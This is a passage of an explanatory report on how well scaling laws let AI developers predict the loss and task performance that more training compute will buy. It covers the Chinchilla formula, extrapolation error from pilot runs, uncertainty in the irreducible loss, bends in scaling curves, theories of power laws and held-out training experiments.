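# Scaling-curve uncertainty: how well AI developers can predict what more compute will buy

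## What a scaling curve is and what a developer would need to know

A scaling curve shows how an AI model's performance changes with the compute used to train or run it. Compute is the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The largest training runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which cites an international scientific review. Researchers usually compare such numbers in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

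AI developers commit money to chips and data centres a year or more before they can train anything on them (the delay is called the lead time), so they pay for compute before they know how well the resulting models will perform. To predict this, they can train small models, measure how performance improves with compute, and extend the curve to the amount of compute they are considering buying.

The best-studied curves concern pretraining, the first training stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Developers run the model through billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The loss is the average error of those predictions on data held back from training,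 so lower is better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measures loss as cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 1.9 on this scale means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 15%. No model can reach a loss of zero, which would be perfect prediction, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, someone who has read "she ordered a cup of" cannot know whether "tea" or "coffee" comes next.

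A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to measurements of this kind. It gives loss or performance as a function of compute, model size or data. The scaling curve is the graph of that formula with compute on one axis.

### The standard formula

Researchers now mostly use the form in Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a DeepMind paper that also overturned the 2020 advice on how to divide compute between model size and data:

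L(N,D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pretraining. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute would remove. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by its limited training data. The constants A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The excess loss is L minus E.

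Estimating these five constants requires training multiple models. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found the values that best fit the losses they measured: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

For example, Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. With the constants above, its size penalty is 0.05 and its data penalty is 0.25, for a loss of 1.99. Most of the excess loss therefore comes from too little data. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls such a model data-limited, and calls a model capacity-limited when it is too small for its training data.

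Compute enters because both penalties cost FLOP to reduce. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token: two to pass the token forward through the model and four for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. So C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute. On a fixed budget, a larger model leaves fewer tokens affordable. The best split is the point where making the model slightly larger would lower the size penalty by exactly as much as it raised the data penalty, which happens when

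a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

Solving this together with the budget makes the best N grow as C^(b/(a+b)) and the best D as C^(a/(a+b)). Put those back into the two penalties and each shrinks as the same power of compute. The formula in two variables then collapses to a formula in one:

L − E = K / C^c, with c = ab/(a+b)

The constant K absorbs A, B and the factor of 6. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives the full algebra. On a graph with logarithmic axes, excess loss against compute is a straight line of slope −c if the developer always splits the budget in the best way and keeps the same method and kind of data.

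### One curve in numbers

With a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the compute exponent c is 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies excess loss by 10^−0.154, or 0.70, a cut of about 30%. The table is calculated from the published constants, starting from Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP and assuming the best split at each step.

| Compute, relative to Gopher | Excess loss | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
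|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.24 | 1.93 | 14.5% |
| 10× | 0.17 | 1.86 | 15.6% |
| 100× | 0.12 | 1.81 | 16.4% |
| 1,000× | 0.08 | 1.77 | 17.0% |

Cutting the excess loss by 30% lowers the total loss by less than 4%, because most of the total is a floor that more compute can't reduce. Each further tenfold increase in compute also removes less loss than the one before. Halving the excess loss takes about 90 times the compute.

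That last number depends heavily on the fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to 240 of the original data points, which they read off a published graph. They put the floor at 1.82 and found exponents that imply c = 0.178. With that value, ten times the compute cuts excess loss by about 34%, and halving the excess loss takes about 49 times the compute. The two fits used the same experiments but differed because the published constants had been rounded and the original fitting routine had stopped too early.

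E deserves particular suspicion because no one observes it directly; it is the level towards which the fitted curve flattens. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, and Zhao and Ren likewise treat an exponent as specific to one family of models over the fitted range. A developer wants to predict results beyond that range. The extrapolation distance is how far the predicted model lies beyond the largest model in the fit, measured in orders of magnitude of compute. To test the curve before spending money based on an extrapolation, researchers leave one or more large training runs, called held-out runs, out of the fit and check how closely the curve predicts their results.

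### From money to revenue

To predict what an investment will return, a planner has to estimate four things: how much compute the money buys, how far that compute lowers loss, how much the lower loss improves task performance, and how much revenue the better performance brings in.

How much compute a developer can put into a model depends partly on the prices of chips, buildings and electricity. But only some of the capacity a company buys goes into the model it finally ships. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Small-Scale Experiments* that experiments, rather than the final training run, make up most of the cost of developing a model. Serving customers also takes capacity. Doubling the budget can therefore make the final run much more or much less than twice as large.

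The standard formula, L(N,D), describes only the step from compute to loss, and only for pretraining. Developers can now also put compute into reinforcement learning (RL), a later training stage in which the model tries tasks and receives a reward for success, and into inference, which is the model's use after training. Inference compute grows when the model reasons at length before answering. L(N,D) includes neither RL nor inference compute, so a planner who moves money from pretraining to either of them needs a different curve.

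The next step is to predict performance on downstream tasks from loss. These tasks test something people want a model to do, such as answering questions or fixing code. Loss can improve smoothly while the score on such a test seems to stay flat and then jump. Zhao and Ren give the simplest mechanism. If a task has r steps, the model completes each with probability q, and only a fully correct result counts, then the success rate is q^r. For a task of twenty steps, 80% reliability per step gives a success rate of about 1%, 90% gives 12%, and 99% gives 82%. A planner who saw only the final score early in this climb would have little to extrapolate from.

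Lourie and colleagues assume that models with equal loss have equal capabilities as long as the pretraining data stay the same, but developers do change their data. Even if the assumption holds, a planner cannot use it to predict which capabilities will come with a loss that no model has yet reached.

How much revenue a model's task performance brings in depends on customers, competitors and prices, and loss curves give no information about that link. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a developer's view of the whole chain in *Three Observations* (2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it" and that the value of each equal step in intelligence grows super-exponentially. He therefore saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon.

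Altman's logarithmic rule differs from the loss formula. Under his rule, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, while in the table above, every tenfold increase removes less loss than the last. Both can be true only if each unit of loss removed improves task performance more than the one before it, which is an assumption about how loss relates to task performance. His conclusion about investment depends even more on his claim about value. In the same essay, he wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. If prices fall with costs, a developer that reaches a capability a year late will sell it for roughly a tenth of what it would have fetched on time, and could lose money even if it predicted the model's loss exactly.

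Errors compound along the chain. Suppose, as an invented example, that a planner can estimate each of the four links only to within a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the final figure is uncertain by a factor of about 2.25. If all four errors are in the same direction, the factor is about 5. A steep link also magnifies any error that reaches it. In the twenty-step task, mistaking 97% reliability per step for 98% raises the predicted success rate from 54% to 67%.

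### Conditional and calendar forecasts

A conditional forecast is a prediction of capability given a stated amount of compute and a stated training method. Hoffmann and colleagues made one before they trained their large model, Chinchilla. They predicted that, with the compute used for Gopher, the best model would be about four times smaller and train on about four times as many tokens. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, their formula gives a loss of 1.94, compared with 1.99 for Gopher. The prediction would be the same whether DeepMind trained the model that month or five years later.

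A calendar forecast is a prediction of capability at a stated date, made without knowing what compute and methods will be used. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast early in 2025 that by the beginning of 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems checked by hand, and that agents with only simple tooling would solve 54%. They based the forecast on each model's release date, which they treated as a proxy for growth in training compute and better algorithms. They used release dates partly because most leading developers no longer publish how much compute they train with.

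So a calendar forecast combines a conditional forecast with guesses about how much compute developers will have by then and about algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less compute a better method needs to reach the same performance. It also depends on how performance is measured. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, argues that a defensible dated forecast is a claim about a particular benchmark version and how people ran it, as well as about a curve.

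A developer deciding whether to build a second data centre needs to know the difference between two conditional forecasts, one with the extra compute and one without. Even an accurate trend against dates cannot supply that difference, because compute and methods improved together over the years it covers, and the trend does not separate their contributions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), argues for conditional questions on similar grounds, because a decision-maker can learn little from a bare probability about whether any course of action would change it. The developer still needs forecasts tied to dates, though. Its new compute will arrive after the lead time, when methods have changed and rivals have bought compute of their own, and what the resulting model can earn depends on both.

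The available evidence covers the chain unevenly. Statistical theory and training experiments both address the step from compute to loss. The theory concerns how error should grow with extrapolation distance, and the experiments compare predictions with held-out runs. Some of the experiments also cover downstream tasks. Work on RL and inference compute mostly leaves out loss and plots task scores directly against compute. Trends across released models mostly leave out loss too. They relate compute or release date to benchmark scores or to a time horizon, meaning the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Developers' own predictions cover loss and task performance at full scale, where outsiders can rarely experiment. Expert panels mostly give forecasts by calendar date, which combine the effects of compute and methods. Economic models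 of when to buy compute need assumptions about all four links. Company commitments are direct evidence of how much money goes into compute, but they show only how much executives were willing to bet on revenue.

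## What statistics and theory say about extrapolating a curve

Suppose a developer wants to predict the loss of a large training run from a handful of much smaller pilot runs. If the developer already knows the irreducible loss, and the power law keeps the same exponent up to the larger run, statistics gives an exact formula for the likely error, and that error is small. But neither assumption is safe, and most of the uncertainty comes from whether they hold.

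### Forecast error on a straight line

Taking logarithms of both sides turns the one-variable law, L − E = K/C^c, into a straight line. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of a run's compute and y the natural logarithm of its excess loss. A developer with m pilot runs can fit the line by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. The fitted line passes through the average point (x̄, ȳ), and its slope is

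slope = Σ(xⱼ − x̄)yⱼ / S, where S = Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

The forecast for a new run at x\* starts from ȳ and follows the slope over the distance x\* − x̄. This makes it a weighted sum of the pilot measurements, as Lourie and colleagues show when they trace how an error in one pilot run carries over to the forecast:

forecast = Σhⱼyⱼ, with hⱼ = 1/m + (x\* − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)/S

Now suppose every measurement carries an independent random error of typical size s. The variance of the forecast is then s² times the sum of the squared weights. When the weights are squared and added, the 1/m² terms come to 1/m, the cross terms cancel because the deviations from x̄ sum to zero, and the remaining terms come to (x\* − x̄)²/S. The standard error, meaning the typical size of the forecast's error, is the square root:

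standard error = s × √(1/m + (x\* − x̄)² / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²)

The 1/m part is uncertainty about the height of the line, and the other part is uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further the forecast is from the pilot runs.

With five pilot runs at 10^18, 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP and 2% noise in excess loss, x̄ is 20 and S is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. For a run at 10^24 FLOP, the standard error is 2% × √(0.2 + 16/10), or about 2.7% of the excess loss. At 10^26 it is 2% × √(0.2 + 36/10), or about 3.9%. That run is four orders of magnitude beyond the largest pilot, but the error is only about twice the noise in a single run, because it grows with the number of orders of magnitude, not with compute itself. If the excess loss at 10^26 is 0.12, a 3.9% error is 0.005 in a total loss of about 1.8.

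The weights for the forecast at 10^26 are −1.0, −0.4, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4, from the smallest pilot run to the largest, so errors in the largest and smallest runs matter most. If the developer overstates the excess loss of the smallest run by 5%, the fitted line becomes too steep and the forecast comes out 5% too low. The same error in the largest run makes the forecast 7% too high.

Mistakes like these can fall mostly in one direction. Before training, researchers must choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. They usually try several combinations and keep the best result, but with a limited number of tries, that result tends to be worse than the best attainable loss. Lourie and colleagues derive a rate for the case where training noise is negligible. The expected gap shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where M is the number of combinations tried and γ is the number of hyperparameters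 that effectively matter. Matching the gap that 100 tries leave when two hyperparameters matter takes about 14 tries when only one does, and about 860 when three do. They also find that small models are harder to tune than large ones. With equal effort at every scale, the small pilots would therefore fall furthest short of their best attainable loss, and the forecast would be too optimistic. The formula for the standard error does not include this bias.

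### When the irreducible loss is unknown

A developer must choose a value for the irreducible loss before computing excess loss. To illustrate how much that choice can matter, suppose two fitted curves both give a loss of 2.20 at 10^22 FLOP. One has an irreducible loss of 1.70 and an exponent of 0.154, and the other has an irreducible loss of 1.80 and an exponent of 0.1925. Their excess losses at that point are therefore 0.50 and 0.40. The slope of loss against the logarithm of compute is the exponent times the excess loss, so the curves also have the same slope there (0.154 × 0.50 = 0.1925 × 0.40).

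At 10^26 FLOP, the 1.70 curve predicts a loss of about 1.82 and the 1.80 curve predicts about 1.87. The gap is under 3% of the loss, but on the 1.70 curve it corresponds to about an eightfold difference in compute, since a run of about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP already reaches 1.87. If the 1.80 curve is the true one, a developer who budgets 10^26 FLOP to reach 1.82 would need about 4 × 10^28 FLOP, more than 400 times the budget.

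Small errors in loss become large errors in compute because the curve is so flat. For small changes,

change in ln C ≈ −(change in L) / (c × excess loss)

On the 1.70 curve, the denominator is 0.077 at 10^22 FLOP and 0.019 at 10^26. An error of 0.01 in loss therefore corresponds to about 14% more compute at 10^22 FLOP and about 70% more at 10^26. The gap between the two curves is nearly 40% of the excess loss that more compute could still remove, though it is small relative to the total loss.

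A wider range of pilots would rule out this exact pair of curves, but not the value 1.80. At 10^18 FLOP, the 1.70 curve gives a loss of 3.77 and the 1.80 curve gives 4.16, but a developer who believed in 1.80 would refit the other constants to all five pilots. If the 1.70 curve is true, the refitted curve has an exponent of 0.173 and stays within 2% of the excess loss at every pilot, which is inside the noise. Its forecast for 10^26 FLOP is 1.88, even further from the truth than the original 1.80 curve's forecast.

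The table repeats the earlier calculation for the same five pilots, assuming the 1.70 curve is true, and adds the case where the developer must estimate the irreducible loss along with the other constants. The last column uses a linear approximation to the curve.

| Forecast at | Standard error, irreducible loss known | Standard error, irreducible loss estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 1.5% of excess loss | 1.9% |
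| 10^23 FLOP | 2.1% | 5.5% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.7% | 12% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.3% | 23% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3.9% | 40% |

Not knowing the irreducible loss barely affects the developer's prediction error near the pilots, but makes it ten times larger four orders of magnitude beyond them. The five pilots determine the irreducible loss only to within about 0.08, so 1.70 and 1.80 are both compatible with them. In actual training experiments, Lourie and colleagues also found that estimates of this constant varied greatly from one sample of runs to another.

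Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for the same ambiguity in four published sets of pilot runs. They fitted the five-constant formula for loss to each set with the standard routine, which starts a search from many points and keeps the best result. They then looked for other values of the constants that matched the data at least as well, and compared the predictions at 300 times the compute of the largest pilot. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the extreme fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

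Part of that spread reflects poor searching. The standard routine's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the minimum, so many other fits could match it. To separate poor searching from real ambiguity, Mlodozeniec and Frei built a method that divides the space of possible constants into boxes, calculates the lowest fitting error that each box could contain, and discards the boxes where that error is too high. On an artificial data set, two fits that were both within 1% of the lowest possible fitting error still differed by a factor of 74.6 in compute, a disagreement that better software cannot remove.

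These ranges include every fit within a chosen tolerance, without weighing which is more likely, so they are not confidence intervals. The extreme fits may have constants that few researchers would believe. Still, the ranges show that a single fitted curve can leave out others that also fit the data within the tolerance but have very different consequences for a budget.

The choice of pilots can also make the fit ambiguous. Many developers train every pilot with the same number of tokens per parameter, often about 20, because that ratio is close to the best use of compute. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) show in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that a fixed ratio makes it hard to separate the penalty for limited size from the penalty for limited data. Both penalties shrink together as the models grow, and only the small difference between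 their exponents (0.34 and 0.28 in the Chinchilla fit) distinguishes them. The pilots therefore determine the sum of the penalties much better than either penalty alone.

A developer needs to know the two penalties separately, rather than just their sum, only if it changes the ratio of model size to data, perhaps by training a smaller model on more text to make it cheaper to run. In tests by Kricheli and colleagues on models of 5 to 77 million parameters, pilots with varied ratios predicted held-out models better in 97.3% of comparisons. They also checked 24 published sets of pilots against a threshold for separating the two penalties, and 13 failed. Most of the 13 missed by less than a factor of four, which Kricheli and colleagues regard as a sign that the split between model size and data is weakly determined, not that the fit is useless.

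### When the line bends

So far the exponent has stayed the same at every scale. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula for curves whose exponent changes. It joins several power laws with smooth bends, so that the graph on logarithmic axes is a series of nearly straight pieces. With one bend, and in the notation used here for loss and compute, it is

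L = E + (K/C^c) × (1 + (C/C₁)^(1/f))^(−g × f)

C₁ is the compute at which the bend occurs, g is the change in the exponent, and f sets how gradual the bend is. Far below C₁, the added factor is almost exactly 1, so the formula is the ordinary power law. Far above C₁, the factor behaves like (C/C₁)^(−g), so the exponent becomes c + g. A negative g means progress slows. Caballero and colleagues use the same form for test scores and other measures, and with more bends it can describe performance that gets worse before it gets better.

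An invented example shows why data from before a bend are so little help. In it, the exponent of the 1.70 curve falls from 0.154 to 0.10 around 10^24 FLOP, with f = 1, which spreads the change over about two orders of magnitude. At 10^22 FLOP, the largest pilot, the bend raises the excess loss by 0.05%, which is too little to detect in 2% noise. At 10^26 FLOP, it raises the excess loss by 28%, so the loss is about 1.86 instead of 1.82. Without the bend, a fifth of the compute would have reached the same loss.

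Caballero and colleagues ran into this limit with a small model that learned to add four-digit numbers. They trained it on data sets of different sizes and averaged more than 1,000 runs at each size. The curve bent sharply at around 415 training examples, and they could extrapolate it accurately only with results from data sets of at least 720 examples. When they simulated the curve without noise, as if they had unlimited repeats, they still needed points up to the bend, at about 415. Extra repeats don't remove the limit because a curve that will bend sharply is practically identical, before the bend, to one that won't.

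In broader tests, their formula gave the most accurate extrapolation on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks. No rival formula was the most accurate on more than 14% and 10%, respectively. In most of these tests, though, the points used to fit the curve already included a bend that came before the held-out points. The results therefore support using the formula to continue a curve past a bend that researchers have already seen, rather than to predict a new one.

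More flexible formulas also need more data. Adding a single bend to the ordinary law raises the number of constants from three to six, which the five pilots in the example could not determine. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most methods return one best curve, although extrapolations are inherently uncertain even with formulas that perform reasonably well. A Bayesian method instead starts with a distribution of plausible curves and updates it with the data to produce a range. The range shows uncertainty that a single curve omits, but far beyond the pilots it depends mostly on which curves the researcher thought plausible at the start.

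### Why loss follows power laws

If researchers had a good theory of why loss follows a power law, they might also know where the law should end, which they cannot learn from the pilots. Zhao and Ren explain two of the main proposals.

One theory compares learning to drawing a map at finer and finer resolution. Suppose the data vary in d independent directions and the model divides that space into N regular cells, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d). The error inside a cell shrinks as a power s of its width, where s is larger for smoother targets, so the overall error falls as N^(−s/d). This accounts for both the power law and its small exponent. With ten directions and s = 1, halving the error takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as many cells.

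The other proposal concerns rare features of the data. It assumes that the r-th most common feature occurs with probability proportional to r^(−p) and adds an error proportional to r^(−w) until the model has seen it. After D examples, the model has probably seen the features up to about rank D^(1/p). The total error from the rarer features is proportional to D^(−(w−1)/p), which is again a power law. As Zhao and Ren note, the derivation also assumes that examples are independent and that the model learns a feature after seeing it once.

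Both accounts are plausible, but it is easy to make them fit. Setting p = 1.25 and w = 1.35 gives an exponent of 0.28, and so does setting p = 1.5 and w = 1.42. Matching a measured exponent is weak evidence for a theory if the theory's inputs are free to vary.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, avoid this by measuring the inputs separately. Their theory concerns how loss falls with the amount of training text when model size and compute are not the constraint. It depends on two properties of a text:

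- Words further apart are less closely related. The strength of the correlation between two tokens falls with the distance t between them, as t^(−β).
- More context makes the next token easier to predict. The remaining uncertainty approaches its minimum as t^(−γ), where t is the number of preceding tokens available.

A model can use only correlations that stand out from chance. In a text of D tokens, the noise in measured correlations is proportional to D^(−1/2). Setting the correlation at distance t, t^(−β), equal to that noise gives the longest usable distance, which grows as D^(1/(2β)). Substituting this distance into the rule for context shows that the excess loss falls as D^(−γ/(2β)). The derivation assumes that the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance well.

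Cagnetta and colleagues tested the prediction on two collections of text, with models that they trained from scratch.

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent γ/(2β) | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by AI models) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 95% interval overlaps the prediction in fits to up to the first 10 of 12 points |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 95% interval overlaps the prediction with all 8 points |

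The theory passes this test, which is stricter than choosing p and w to suit the answer. Counting every possible context directly is infeasible, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models. The prediction therefore doesn't come from text alone. Different kinds of model gave consistent values, which supports their view that γ is a property of the text.

Forecasters still face large uncertainty. An error of 0.025 in the WikiText exponent changes the predicted excess loss by about 26% over a 10,000-fold increase in data. The theory also predicts only the exponent for data. Forecasting the loss for a given compute budget also requires the irreducible loss, the constant in front of the power law and the effect of model size.

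The theory suggests how its own curve could bend. In WikiText, correlations weaken at one rate up to a distance of about 32 tokens and at another rate beyond it. Cagnetta and colleagues used the short-distance rate because their models had too little data to exploit longer distances. If the theory is right, a model with enough data to exploit them should follow a different exponent. The models in their experiments could use context only a few tens of tokens back, while leading models now train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether their result holds at that scale.

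The other explanations also have limits. If the list of rare features is finite, the power law eventually gives way to a faster, exponential decline towards the irreducible loss. Researchers also disagree about the underlying cause. Cagnetta and colleagues cite work by Barkeshli and colleagues that found power laws in models trained on random walks, where the data had no explicit power-law structure. Several mechanisms can produce the same straight line over the range that researchers have tested but different curves beyond it, and no current theory guarantees that the line continues.

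These theories also don't predict performance on tasks from loss. Loss is an average over all tokens, and a task may depend on very few of them. Suppose that one token in 10,000 requires multi-step arithmetic, and that a larger model raises its probability of getting such tokens right from 1% to 90%. That would be a large gain for anyone who needs arithmetic, but it would lower the average loss by only 0.00045, a tenth of the noise in the straight-line forecast at 10^26. The rare-feature account has the same problem, because the total error falls smoothly while the model learns each feature at a different point, and we can't predict those points from the total.

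### Three errors to report separately

A forecaster should give separate figures for the uncertainty due to noise, the irreducible loss and the form of the curve, because different evidence reduces each.

The figure for noise is the standard error from the straight-line formula. Repeating the runs divides it by the square root of the number of repeats, but does not reduce error from poor tuning that affects every repeat in the same way.

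The forecaster can account for uncertainty in the irreducible loss by reporting the range of forecasts from all the values that fit the pilots acceptably. In the five-run example, adding one run at 10^24 FLOP cuts the standard error at 10^26 from 40% of the excess loss to about 8%. In theory, repeating the five small pilots about 24 times each would do as well with roughly a quarter of the compute, provided that errors are independent and the power law holds from 10^18 FLOP upwards. Unlike the repeats, the larger run partly tests whether the power law holds.

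Because the form of the curve is uncertain, a forecaster should give a separate forecast for each plausible form, such as 1.82 if the exponent holds and 1.86 if it drops to 0.10 beyond 10^24 FLOP. A held-out run can rule out a bend below its scale, but not one above it. Any probabilities the forecaster assigns to these forms are largely judgement, and combining them with the noise in a single margin of error would make them look like measurements.

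## Training experiments that predict large models from small ones

Statistical theory gives the likely error of a forecast if a power law continues, but only a larger training run can show whether it does. Researchers therefore test scaling laws by training a series of small models, called a ladder, with the same method and kind of data. They fit a formula to the results and use it to predict the result of a larger run that was left out of the fit.

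The gap between the predicted and actual results of the held-out run reflects all sources of error together, including poor tuning and any bend in the scaling curve below that run's size. However, the comparison tests the scaling law only for the method and data used in these training runs.

Researchers usually report errors in loss as percentages of the total loss, which makes them look small. A 1% error in loss corresponds to a factor of 2.5 to 3 in compute on Hoffmann and colleagues' published curve at 100 times Gopher's compute, where the loss is 1.81.

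### The dispute over model size and data

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times larger and train it on about 1.8 times as much text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. The difference compounds, so after a thousandfold increase in compute, the second recipe calls for more than 20 times as many tokens per parameter as the first.

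Lourie and colleagues blame the 2020 advice for early large models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher, being trained on too little text. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, a balanced model could have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of the compute.

Both groups had fitted smooth curves to real training runs. Pearce and Song (2024) and Porian et al. (2024) traced the disagreement to choices that matter most in small models. One is whether to count the parameters in the embedding, a table that converts each token into a list of numbers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a small model might have 13 million parameters in the embedding and 3 million elsewhere, while a large one might have 0.4 billion and 64 billion. The large model is about 4,000 times the size of the small one if the embedding is counted, and about 20,000 times if it isn't. Kaplan and colleagues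 left the embedding out, which made the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it did.

Porian and others also pointed to the warm-up, the period at the start of training when researchers gradually raise the learning rate. A warm-up of fixed length takes up a larger share of a short run, which disadvantages the smallest runs. A third cause was that the best hyperparameters change with scale, so a setting that suits one model size can handicap another. Each of these choices changes the slope of the fitted line.

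### Tuning the small models

To measure how much tuning matters, Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked them on models with 67 to 134 million, and tested them on a model with 268 million. The test model was eight times the size of the largest fitted model, so training it would take about 60 times the compute if training data grew in proportion to model size.

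With 4 random combinations of hyperparameters at each scale, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy for a reliable fit. A law was clear with 64 but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

Small models need so many tries because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best attainable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 73% chance of including a combination that good for the larger model, but only a 28% chance for the smaller one. The smaller model needs 16 tries to reach 73%.

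Other choices mattered less or only improved a law that was already visible. Reducing the learning rate during training cut the squared error on the test model by 98%, and tuning separately for each combination of model size and data cut it by half. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. This result is compatible with the explanation of the 2020 dispute, because a fit can predict the total loss well even if it gets the split of compute between model size and data wrong.

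These results partly address a 2025 survey by Li and others, which found that scaling laws built on models of 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues argue that researchers had tuned those models too little. Thorough tuning is practical at this scale, since a model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

But tuning does not remove the uncertainty about the irreducible loss. Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to independent samples of 128 runs, and the curves agreed well near the data but diverged farther from it.

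That uncertainty can reverse a decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer, the standard design for language models: pre-norm, which rescales the numbers before each processing block, and post-norm, which rescales them afterwards. Pre-norm did better over the range of sizes tested. When the researchers let each version have its own irreducible loss, the fitted curves crossed beyond that range, putting post-norm ahead. When they made both versions share one irreducible loss, pre-norm stayed ahead. The extrapolated curves alone therefore could not settle which version was better. The researchers recommend pre-norm, partly because post-norm was harder to tune at every size.

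### A formula in which size and data interact

Researchers can also reduce the error by changing the formula. In Hoffmann and colleagues' version, the penalty for limited model size is the same however much data the model trains on. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested that assumption on large grids of training runs. They found that increasing model size and data together lowers loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. Their formula adds one constant, k, which lets the two penalties interact:

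L(N,D) = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

Setting k to 1 gives the older formula. On the two main grids, the best fits had k between 0.31 and 0.45.

One grid, which Li and others published as Farseer, contains 404 combinations of model size and data. Videau and colleagues trained the other, which contains 134. For each grid, they held out the largest models and the longest training runs. They also predicted the loss of a few runs beyond the grid in both model size and data, seven for Farseer and three for their own. The table gives the average error as a percentage of total loss.

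| Held-out runs | Older formula | Formula with k |
|---|---|---|
| Farseer, larger models | 1.48% | 0.47% |
| Farseer, more data | 1.98% | 0.88% |
| Farseer, beyond the grid in both | 2.46% | 2.31% |
| Own grid, larger models | 0.83% | 0.39% |
| Own grid, more data | 1.44% | 0.58% |
| Own grid, beyond the grid in both | 5.17% | 0.70% |

The new formula is clearly better at predicting larger models or longer training separately. The evidence that it is better at predicting both at once is weaker, because it rests on ten runs and, for Farseer, the two formulas differ by less than the variation between repeated fits.

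Videau and colleagues also ran a test closer to the problem a developer faces. They sorted the Farseer runs into 14 groups by tokens per parameter, held out the eight runs in each group that used the most compute, and predicted them from the rest. The new formula's average error was 0.60%, compared with 2.34% for the older one. A separate power law for each group had an error of 0.99%. A developer that has already fixed its ratio of data to model size could therefore predict reasonably well with a simple curve.

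The irreducible loss remained uncertain even though predictions improved. Switching formulas lowered its estimate from 1.75 to 1.14 on Videau and colleagues' own grid, and from 0.45 to almost zero on Farseer. Videau and colleagues don't conclude that the irreducible loss is zero. A smaller k makes the curve flatten more slowly, which can look like a lower irreducible loss, and none of their runs was large enough to distinguish the two.

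The formulas also imply different ways to divide compute between model size and training data. On Farseer, their recommended tokens per parameter differ by about a factor of ten when extrapolated one order of magnitude beyond the data. The best ratio falls with compute on Farseer but rises on the other grid. So there is still no general answer to how to divide compute, the question on which Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed, and a developer would have to work it out for its own data and model design.

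### From loss to task scores

Researchers usually forecast performance on a downstream task in two steps. They fit loss against compute, then fit accuracy against loss, and chain the two formulas. The method assumes that models with the same loss do equally well on the task. Lourie and colleagues checked this for pre-norm and post-norm models and found that both followed the same trend on several easy tests, but they had trained both on the same data.

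Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, 2024) tested the two-step method on 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the models on three collections of web text and, as developers often do, gave some of them much more text per parameter than the amount that minimises loss for a given compute budget.

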